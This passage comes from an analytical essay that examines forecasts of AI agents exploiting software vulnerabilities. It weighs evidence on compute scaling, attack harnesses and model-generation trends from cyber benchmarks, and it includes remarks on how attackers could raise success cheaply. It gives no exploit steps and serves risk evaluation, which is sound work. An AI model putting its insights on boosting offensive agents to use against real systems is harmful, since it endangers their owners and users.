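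This result was puzzling because the formula for repeated attempts predicts a much faster fall. If *p* is 10%, the failure rate is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that failure on each individual problem did fall as fast as the formula predicts. The average fell more slowly because the problems varied in difficulty. Easy problems soon stop contributing failures, and the average then depends on a small number of problems with a tiny chance of success. The paper proves that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p* to the power *b* − 1.

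A wide enough range of task difficulty can also produce the near-equal gains per doubling that AISI observed. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. The right-hand column below adds a fifth group of the same size, made up of impossible tasks.

| Attempts per task | Share solved, all tasks possible | Share solved, one-fifth impossible |
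|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 15% |
| 100 | 43% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 80% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, success on each suite rises by an almost constant amount with every tenfold increase in attempts, about 25 points on one suite and 20 on the other. An evaluator who stopped there couldn't tell that success on one suite would later level off, because the curve bends only when agents run out of difficult but possible tasks.

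Schaeffer and colleagues used their explanation to make forecasts with less compute. They estimated how single-attempt success rates vary across problems and used that to calculate the success rate with more attempts, instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data where the true exponent was known, their error in estimating it was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve.

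However, this method has the same weakness as the line when used to forecast whether success will reach 100%. If an agent fails a task 1,000 times out of 1,000, we can conclude only that its success rate is probably well below 1%. The method estimates the rest by assuming a smooth distribution, which treats every unsolved task as solvable. Any forecast built on a pure power law will eventually approach 100%, because that limit is part of the formula.

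### Telling a straight line from a ceiling

Suppose that an agent solves 60% of the tasks in a suite with up to 10 million tokens each, and 70% with up to 100 million. At least three curves fit these invented results perfectly:

| Tokens per task | Straight line | Levels off at 80% | Each tenfold increase removes a quarter of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 million | 70% | 70% | 70% |
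| 1 billion | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 78% | 83% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 79% | 87% |

The straight line reaches 100% at 100 billion tokens. The second curve halves its distance from 80% with each tenfold increase in tokens, so it never exceeds 80%. The third approaches 100% but would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ tokens per task to reach 99%. With only the first two rows, a forecaster has no statistical reason to prefer the straight line.

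The budgets in the lower rows of the table are large but attainable. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At those prices, 100 billion tokens would cost about $85,000 with Opus or $1,190 with DeepSeek.

To separate the curves, the evaluator should continue the unsuccessful runs up to 1 billion tokens. This would solve a third of the remaining tasks if success follows the straight line, but only a sixth if it has a ceiling of 80%. About 40 unsolved tasks would usually be enough to tell these apart, and the runs would cost about $34,000 at the Opus price. A fresh sample from the whole suite would need about 440 tasks, because the evaluator would then have to distinguish an 80% success rate from 75%.

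To measure the effect of a larger budget, the evaluator should continue the old runs rather than start new ones, because some failed tasks would succeed on a second try even at the old budget. If the old runs can't be continued, new runs at the old budget would show how much of the gain came from retrying.

The share of remaining failures that each increase removes also helps check any straight-line forecast. In the example, this share must rise from 25% to 33%, then 50%, then 100% for the line to hold. But the remaining tasks are the ones agents have found hardest, so the share would normally stay the same or fall. A constant share matches the third curve. A falling share suggests a ceiling, and human experts would then need to examine the remaining tasks to judge whether anyone could exploit them.

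Success can stop growing with compute because of the agent's limitations rather than the task's difficulty. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other AI models further to improve them. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tests, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one. A hacking agent with the same habit would see its success rate level off on vulnerabilities that a better agent could exploit.

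### Why exploits respond well to extra compute

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. If an agent writes 20 exploits and each has a 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one works. But if the attacker cannot test them and has to pick one at random, the chance of picking a working exploit is still 10%.

Heelan pointed out that exploits are usually easy to test. When one fails, an error message or an unexpected crash can help the agent correct the next version.

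Results from other fields support this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers. This raised the success rate by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. On HealthBench, which grades medical advice against criteria written by doctors, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks and found that performance levelled off as runs got longer. Parallel attempts also helped less than they could have, because the agents were poor at recognising which attempts had succeeded.

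AISI also expects compute to help most where agents can check their work, but it lists where and why compute helps as an open question. In its cyber tests, agents had an especially reliable check because the harness reported whether they had completed the task. An attacker's agent gets comparable feedback only if it practises on a copy of the target that behaves like the real one.

Checking whether an agent has found a flaw can be harder than checking whether it has exploited one. A crash is easy to notice, but the museum's website looks normal when it shows a visitor someone else's receipt. To recognize such a flaw, an agent has to know who is supposed to see what. Extra compute may therefore help less with finding this kind of flaw than with writing exploits for known flaws.

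### The exponential cost of finding new flaws

Security researchers faced a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of randomly varied inputs to another program and checks whether it crashes. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines and found thousands of bugs.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked what additional machines would achieve. They used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs. They then calculated the effect of extra machines by speeding up the recorded results, optimistically assuming that machines share their discoveries instantly.

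With twice as many machines, a fuzzer would find the same flaws in half the time, so 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in nearly six hours. But finding more vulnerabilities in a fixed amount of time required multiplying the number of machines for each new one. Suppose that Google's machines had stopped finding flaws, and that 100 times as many then found five more. Under the researchers' law, another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, would find at most about another five.

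Their explanation is essentially the same as the one for AI agents' smooth curves. A fuzzer is very likely to hit some flaws and extremely unlikely to hit others, so each increase in speed lets it find only the next few. The law would not hold if all flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one remained.

Whether the law applies to AI agents depends on the version of the forecast. Most tests of AI exploitation give the agent a particular vulnerability or target. This task resembles using a fuzzer to look for one particular flaw, where the chance of success rises roughly in proportion to the number of machines until it approaches 100%. Böhme and Falk's result therefore gives little reason to doubt that compute can bring success on a given flaw close to certainty, provided the flaw is exploitable and the agent has some chance on each attempt. It counts much more strongly against the claim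 that agents will find and exploit every vulnerability in a product.

The law could be weaker for agents than for fuzzers. A simple fuzzer tries inputs at random, so its chance of hitting a given flaw stays the same throughout a run. An agent can read the code, guess where a flaw might be and learn from failed tests, so its chances can improve as it works. AISI's results suggest that returns still diminish despite this learning, because agents also gained a fixed number of points each time compute doubled. But AISI tested agents on tasks with known solutions, not on finding new flaws in real programs.

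The law also applies only while the tool stays the same. Böhme and Falk quote a researcher who objected that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that a better fuzzer can reduce the compute needed to find it by orders of magnitude. Progress on The Last Ones fits this objection. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. A forecaster who applied the fuzzing law to GPT-4o would have greatly overestimated how many tokens those extra steps would take in 2026.

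A short plateau is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling, because a curve that flattens may rise again even if the tool stays the same. When the researchers fuzzed the program libxml2 for longer, the amount of code they reached suddenly began to grow faster. On another program, Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, but a longer run might have ended that plateau too.

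AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that better AI will keep exposing flaws that earlier tools could not find. AISLE is a security vendor and benefits if customers believe this, but the long history of fuzzing gives the argument some support. If the argument is right, each better tool will add to the list of flaws that agents would have to exploit to reach "100% of vulnerabilities".

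A direct test would be to run the same agent on one large, well-maintained program at several compute budgets and count the distinct new flaws it finds at each. If each doubling of compute added about the same number, the fuzzing law would apply to agents too. If the count stopped rising, that would show that this agent had found all it could, but not how many flaws remained.

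## Measuring how much the harness adds

A better harness can raise an agent's success rate without any change to the model. The forecast assumes these gains will continue, so a forecaster needs to know how large they have been and how much came from extra compute.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as whatever controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect, and when a run ends. In practice, this covers tools, memory, checks, division of work and retries. A harness that loads the museum's pages, keeps notes and starts again after a failure could also check whether the receipt on the screen belongs to someone else, or divide the work among several copies of the model.

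A harness with poor tools wastes the agent's budget. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) had agents find flaws in open-source projects with a median of about 613,000 lines of code. The OpenHands harness often loaded whole files when only a small part was relevant. Claude Code searched for the relevant passages and kept a task list, so it could explore further for the same money.

Checks help most when the result comes from outside the model. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), agents repaired their mistakes when the harness returned a usable signal, but often missed errors when they checked their final work against their own criteria. Dividing the work among several agents helps less reliably. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that it helped two Anthropic models but not two leading models from other companies on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

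Retries work better when the agent learns why it failed. Shi and colleagues gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. This raised overall success from 34.1% to 41.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers attribute the gain to the explanation, because second attempts without guidance mostly failed again. But the explanation came from the benchmark's checks, which a real attacker would not have.

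### Separating better organisation from higher spending

Some harnesses raise success mainly by keeping the model working longer. That gain comes from extra compute, so a forecaster who has already allowed for larger compute budgets would count it twice. To isolate the effect of how a harness organises the work, an evaluator has to hold the compute budget, model and tasks fixed.

Agents with the same spending limit may still spend different amounts. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding harnesses on the XBOW benchmark, which has 104 web applications with built-in flaws. Each agent could spend up to $0.75 per application. Codex solved 70 applications in each of two passes, while OpenCode solved 57 and then 54, and Pi solved 58 and then 46.

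A Codex pass cost about $28, while an OpenCode or Pi pass cost about $12 because those harnesses stopped earlier on many tasks. Two OpenCode passes cost $24 and solved 67 applications between them, and two Pi passes solved 65 for the same price. Codex's lead is at least 12 applications when each harness gets one pass, but 5 or fewer when the other two get a second pass, which makes the spending roughly equal. Dhakal and colleagues credit Codex with making good use of its extra exploration, but an attacker could have got most of the same result by running a cheaper harness twice.

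Chance differences between runs also complicate these comparisons. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on 45 difficult software repairs, then reran many of the combinations unchanged. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, but with another model it scored 14 points above one of them. Most earlier comparisons had run each combination only once, and a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 12 points only about half the time.

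Harnesses often differ more in how many tokens they use than in how often they succeed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task between harnesses whose success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explained 2.7% of the variation in success on coding tasks, the harness 0.3%, and the task itself 32%. Yet the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. For an attacker short of money, halving the tokens needed is as good as doubling the budget, which added about five percentage points to the success rate in AISI's example.

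### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen reported a far larger effect in its Cyber Weapon Index, published in *The Offensive Frontier*. The firm tested 18 American and Chinese models without a harness. Each model controlled an attacker's computer directly, issuing one command at a time. Half of its score came from finding flaws in compiled software and half from how far it got through a seven-stage break-in to a company network, both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen judged progress from the network's logs rather than the models' own reports.

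| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Break-in | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt that began with a stolen login, and it was the only model to take full control without one. But Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* described this as closing the 67-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Mythos in Booz Allen's ranking.

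The published evidence doesn't support that figure. Booz Allen gave no score, number of runs or budget for the test with the harness. If the harness had raised Sonnet 5's break-in score to Mythos's 86 but left its flaw-finding score at zero, Sonnet 5's index would be 43, not 80. Booz Allen was probably referring only to the break-in, since it says elsewhere that simple supporting software helped weaker models get further after they had stalled just short of full control.

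The smaller claim that a weaker model with a harness can match a stronger model without one is plausible. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with the best harness that other models built for it outscored GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks. But in this comparison, as in Booz Allen's, only one of the models had a harness. Real attackers would use a harness with either model, and Booz Allen reported no result for Mythos with one.

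Outside confirmation would also be useful because Booz Allen sells cyber defence and, as The Next Web points out, launched a product for disrupting AI attackers alongside the index. The report also seems to contradict itself, stating that all nine leading models tested on a real, previously unseen flaw scored zero, but that Mythos understood this flaw well enough to exploit it. An independent evaluator could settle the main question by running Sonnet and Mythos in the same harness, on the same network and with equal token budgets, enough times to rule out luck.

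### Controlled comparisons on security tasks

Better-controlled tests have found smaller gains. Dhakal and colleagues compared plain Codex with the published scores of two harnesses built for security testing. MAPTA assigns separate roles to several agents and validates their exploits. It solved 76.9% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-5, while Codex averaged 67.3%. PentestGPT V2 adds planning, memory and a search over possible attacks. It solved 85.0% with GPT-5.2, while Codex solved 79.8%.

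These leads amount to about ten tasks and about five tasks. Codex's two passes with GPT-5 disagreed on 22 of the 104 tasks, so luck could easily produce a five-task lead but would less often produce a ten-task lead. MAPTA also cost less per task than Codex ($0.21 against $0.27), which suggests that its gain came from better organisation. However, the researchers did not rerun either specialised harness, and they had to repair about 40 of the test applications, so the harnesses may not have faced identical tasks.

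Two passes of plain Codex together solved slightly more tasks than either specialised harness did in its published result. With GPT-5, those two passes cost more than twice as much as MAPTA's run. When the researchers added security advice to Codex's prompt, Codex cost more and solved fewer tasks.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. Plain Codex solved 67.3% of tasks with GPT-5 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The newer model had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 tasks (86%) within the original limit of $0.75 per task.

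The test by Shi and colleagues is larger, with 615 real flaws and the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes for each run. Sonnet 4.5 found, triggered and patched a flaw in 10.6% of tasks with Claude Code and 5.4% with OpenHands, a gap that is probably not due to chance. With a $2 limit, Claude Code scored 5.5%, about the same as OpenHands with five times the budget. These tasks required only a crash, though, so the result may not carry over to working exploits.

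### What a harness can compute that its model cannot

In October 2026, Gai, Block and Risteski gave a theoretical reason why even a simple harness can add something the model lacks (*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*). They studied the problem of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another when some connections run only one way.

Suppose a model can answer only one kind of question, whether computer A connects directly to computer B. The harness keeps a list of the computers it has reached so far. It asks the model whether any computer on the list connects directly to each of the others, adds those that do, and repeats this until it reaches the target or finds nothing new. The harness can therefore determine whether a route to the target exists, even though the model only looks up direct connections.

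The model could not do this alone in one step, because language models have a fixed number of layers and a route can be any length. The paper proves that no model with a fixed number of layers and a realistic (polynomial) size can solve every case of the route problem in one pass, or even with a written chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that some problems in NL, the class that contains the route problem, lie outside TC⁰, the class of problems such a model can solve.

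The researchers saw a similar gap in an experiment with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The model solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems in a harness that called it 85 times per problem. When they trained it to reproduce the harness's work in a single response, it levelled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Longer written reasoning also closed the gap on arithmetic problems.

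The theorem supports the forecast's premise about harnesses in one respect, because it shows that a harness can extend what a model can compute. But the harness does this by calling the model many times, which also uses compute. The theorem doesn't cover models that reason at length, as leading models now do. It also gives no reason to expect 100% success, since even the best possible harness will fail if no route to the target exists.

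### Estimating headroom from several harnesses

If a model fails a task in one harness but solves it in another, the task was within the model's ability. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a better harness might help by counting the tasks the model solves in at least one of several harnesses, a count called the union.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source harnesses on 300 software repair tasks, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best harness solved 147 tasks (49%), while 184 (61%) were solved by at least one harness and only 52 by all five. A harness that combined the strengths of all five could therefore have solved 37 more tasks than the best one.

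The researchers attribute those 37 tasks to harness design, but some of the gain probably came from having five attempts instead of one. Suppose the best harness always solved 110 of the tasks and had an even chance on each of another 74. It would solve 147 in an average run and about 182 in total across five runs. Liu and Han found this kind of randomness in practice. The tasks that only one harness solved in one run were not the ones that it alone solved in the next. Running the best harness five times would have shown how much the other four added beyond the extra attempts.

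The union is also not an upper limit, since a sixth harness or a second run of the same five might have solved more. The 61% measures what GPT-4o achieved with those harnesses and that number of attempts. A better model can solve a much larger share. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of a related but different set of 391 repairs in each of three harnesses.

A smaller study of security tasks found a similar pattern. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-range model in five harnesses on 33 hacking puzzles. The two best harnesses solved 15 puzzles each, and the four main harnesses solved 17 different puzzles between them. The paper calls the other 16 puzzles the model's "hard ceiling", but the fifth harness solved one of them.

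When the four main harnesses ran side by side and could share notes, they solved 19 puzzles. Luck explains this result at least as well as cooperation, the explanation given by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for a security company. A harness that never read or wrote any notes solved three of the five puzzles that the paper lists as gains over an earlier run without shared notes.

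Running an agent many times on each task in each harness can show whether a harness lets it solve more tasks or only solve the same tasks more reliably. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) made this comparison on tasks outside security. On one legal benchmark, an optimised harness raised the success rate of single attempts by 25 points, but its lead over the original harness was only 3 points after 64 attempts per task, so it had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

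In the same study, however, changing the harness made a large difference on a question about the producer of a film. The original harness never found the right article in 128 attempts, because it repeated the question as its second search. The optimised harness used its second search to look up the intermediate link it had just identified, and the model answered correctly 122 times out of 128. An evaluator who saw only the first 128 failures might have concluded that the model could not answer the question. Such gains were less common across the hardest questions in the benchmark. The model solved 71% of them at least once with the original harness and 71% to 73% with the optimised versions, while a larger model solved 78% with the original harness.

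### Whether stronger models absorb the gains

As models improve, they may learn to do what harnesses now do for them, and several studies appear to show this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode's lead over a minimal harness fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found a gap between harnesses of 16 points with GPT-4o but 4 with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts, the best harness added 38.5 points for one of the weakest models and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

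But a gain measured in percentage points has to shrink as success approaches 100%, because fewer failures remain to fix. The share of failures that the better harness removed is a fairer measure:

| Source | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 29% |
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% | 26% |
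| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 20% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude Opus 4/4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 16% |
| *LongHarness Bench* | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 39% |
| *LongHarness Bench* | GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 36% |
| *LongHarness Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 17% |
| *LongHarness Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 68% | 20% |

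By this measure, the first two sources show little sign of absorption, and the third shows a mixed pattern. The comparisons are rough because the two results from Dhakal and colleagues involve different specialised harnesses, and because choosing the best of several harnesses after the test exaggerates the gain.

Other studies count directly against absorption. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents revised their own harnesses while the model, tools and budget stayed fixed. Success rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, in one case from 44% to 85%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found that, of the Anthropic models tested, Opus was the most sensitive to the harness on harder questions. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), a mid-range model gained the most on software tasks (19 points). A weaker model that often ignored the harness's guidance gained 4 points, and Opus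 4.6, which already solved most of the tasks, gained 3.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better at a set of unfamiliar games with a harness designed for them, even though that harness gave it no extra rules or solutions. Letting the harness control when to restart a game recovered 34% to 60% of the difference. But other improvements used more tokens, and Rodionov could not tell how much of the benefit came from better organisation.

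An evaluator could tell the two positions apart by running several generations of models in both a plain harness and a specialised one, with equal token use and repeated runs. If harness gains continue, the specialised harness should remove about the same share of failures with each new model. If newer models make the specialised harness unnecessary, that share should fall towards zero. Suppose the newest model fails 20% of the tasks in the plain harness. If the specialised harness still removes 28% of failures, the failure rate should drop to about 14%, but if it no longer helps, the rate should stay at 20%. Liu and Han estimate that a test with about 450 tasks would detect a difference of that size roughly four times in five.

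XBOW is now too easy for this test, because GPT-5.5 in plain Codex fails only eight XBOW tasks per pass. A harder set should include tasks that the newest model has failed many times in the plain harness. If specialised harnesses keep solving some of those within the same total budget, better harnesses are still extending what agents can do.

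## Projecting the trend across model generations

On the XBOW web applications, a newer model raised plain Codex's success rate from 67% to 92%, far more than any change of harness did. A forecast of near-certain success therefore depends heavily on how fast models improve. Researchers usually track this improvement with time horizons, which measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

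### How a time horizon works

An evaluator finds out how long human experts need for each task, then runs an agent on all the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 80%. For example, AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon for cyber tasks at 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

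The usual curve gives the odds of success on a task of length *t* as (*h*/*t*)^β, where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1. METR had too little data to measure horizons confidently at 95% success, so a 99% horizon is normally a guess based on the shape of the curve.

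To project the trend, the evaluator plots the best models' horizons against time and fits an exponential, which gives a doubling time. This projection implies that success at every task approaches 100% as the horizon grows, so it cannot be used to identify a task that no agent will ever solve.

### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate for 80% success to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over two years, this revision raises the projected growth in the horizon from 8-fold to about 34-fold.

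Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warned that its fitted exponential was neither a prediction nor a law.

Other groups have found similar rates. A rough research note, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. A later study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for METR's software tasks.

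The horizons themselves differ much more between these studies. The research note estimated a horizon of 6 minutes at 50% success for the best models of July 2025. Lyptus estimated roughly three hours for Opus 4.6, released seven months later. Combining the two figures would give a doubling time of about six weeks, much shorter than either study found within its own data. The studies used different tasks, so a forecaster should compare models only within one data series.

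AISI's 4.7-month estimate also covers a short period, from late 2024 to February 2026, which contains only three or four doublings at that pace. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. It could still depend on the choice of tasks, because every model attempted the same ones.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of cyber tasks, some of the early growth in horizons was relatively easy to achieve. That would not explain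 the recent acceleration, though, since the newest models have horizons well above 30 minutes.

### Why the trend is steeper with more tokens

AISI later re-estimated the trend for models released over the previous year and found that the horizon doubled about 60% more often with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the same speedup applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

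Progress is faster when measured at a larger token budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Suppose a model from a year earlier had gone only from 15 minutes to 30, because it tended to get stuck before using all its tokens. The year's progress would be 3 doublings at the small budget (from 15 minutes to 2 hours) but 4.8 at the large one (from 30 minutes to 14 hours), which is 60% more. The older model's figures are invented, but AISI did find that the gap between older and newer models widens as the budget grows.

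A forecaster should therefore use the trend for the budget an attacker would spend. Applying the small-budget doubling time and adding a fixed gain for extra compute would understate future horizons, because that gain has been growing.

Progress is also uneven. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, but does not give a cause. Chance could account for much of this if each model had only a few attempts per task. Suppose an old model succeeds 70% of the time on every task and a new one 80%. With five attempts each, the new model would still score lower than the old one on about 23% of tasks. Other losses may be real, for instance if a new model has learned to favor an approach that fails on a particular kind of task. The cause matters to a forecaster who expects success on every task, because more attempts would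 make up for bad luck but might not help if the model has lost a skill.

### Irregular's tasks and tiers

Average horizons can hide sudden changes on the hardest tasks. Each task in Irregular's private Atomic Tasks collection tests one basic skill, such as analysing a network protocol. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on the collection's hard tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise also in the second half of 2025.

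The steep rise on the hard tier reflects more than model progress. Each point averages the leading models of the time, and Irregular also changed the harnesses. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and tools.

FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, gives a more direct comparison of two successive OpenAI models. Irregular sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

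| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's gain was largest on the easy challenges, and its successful runs would also have cost substantially less at equal token prices. But Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Human judgements of difficulty evidently predicted these models' performance poorly. Time horizons similarly assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI.

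Overall, the share of solved challenges rose from 15% to 38%. The share cannot keep rising by 23 percentage points per generation, because it would exceed 100% by the third generation after Astra. If each generation instead multiplied the odds of success by about 3.5, as Astra did, the share would rise to 68%, 88%, 96% and then 99%. Two models are too few to establish either pattern, and the second assumes that agents will eventually solve the elite challenges. If they never solved any of those seven, the total could not exceed 97%. But failing all seven is only weak evidence of such a limit, because an agent with a 35% chance on each would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

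### From sometimes succeeding to nearly always succeeding

An agent with a 14-hour horizon at 80% success fails one in five tasks of that length. To estimate how long a task it could complete 99% of the time, a forecaster has to make an assumption about how the risk of failure grows with task length.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed the simplest assumption, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps and one failed step ruined the attempt. The success rate then decays exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the success rate. The horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(*q*) times the horizon at *q*.

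The 99% horizon is 0.045 times the 80% horizon, so an agent with a 14-hour horizon at 80% success would have a 99% horizon of about 38 minutes. The 99% horizon would have to double about 4.5 times to reach 14 hours, which would take about 36 months if it doubles every 8 months and 21 months if it doubles every 4.7.

These times combine estimates made with different token budgets. AISI estimated the 14-hour horizon with 50 million tokens and the 4.7-month doubling time with 2.5 million. With the steeper trend for large budgets, the wait would be about 13 months. An attacker limited to open-weight models would probably wait longer, since the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier when AISI compared them in mid-2026.

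The conversion also depends on the 99% horizon doubling as fast as the 80% one. METR found nearly equal doubling times for its 50% and 80% horizons (207 and 204 days), but nobody has shown that this holds at 99%.

Ord withdrew the assumption of constant risk in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the risk change during a task. A *k* of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6. When the risk falls, more of an agent's failures come early, so the agent does worse on short tasks than Ord's original constant-risk model predicts, and its 99% horizon is shorter.

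The choice of curve makes a large difference even when every curve passes through 80% at 14 hours:

| Assumed curve | 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 8 months each | Wait at 4.7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 38 minutes | 4.5 | 36 months | 21 months |
| METR's type, β = 1 | 34 minutes | 4.6 | 37 months | 22 months |
| METR's type, β = 0.77 | 13 minutes | 6.0 | 48 months | 28 months |
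| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 5 minutes | 7.5 | 60 months | 35 months |

Ord reports an even wider gap when analysts fit the curves directly to METR's data. The 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is then one-twentieth as long as the one from the type of curve METR uses, although both curves fit the results about equally well. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by testing agents on many shorter tasks. For 300 different tasks of about 38 minutes each, the constant-risk model predicts 3 failures and the Weibull curve predicts about 10. These tasks are also much easier to build and run than 14-hour ones.

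### What failures on different tasks can show

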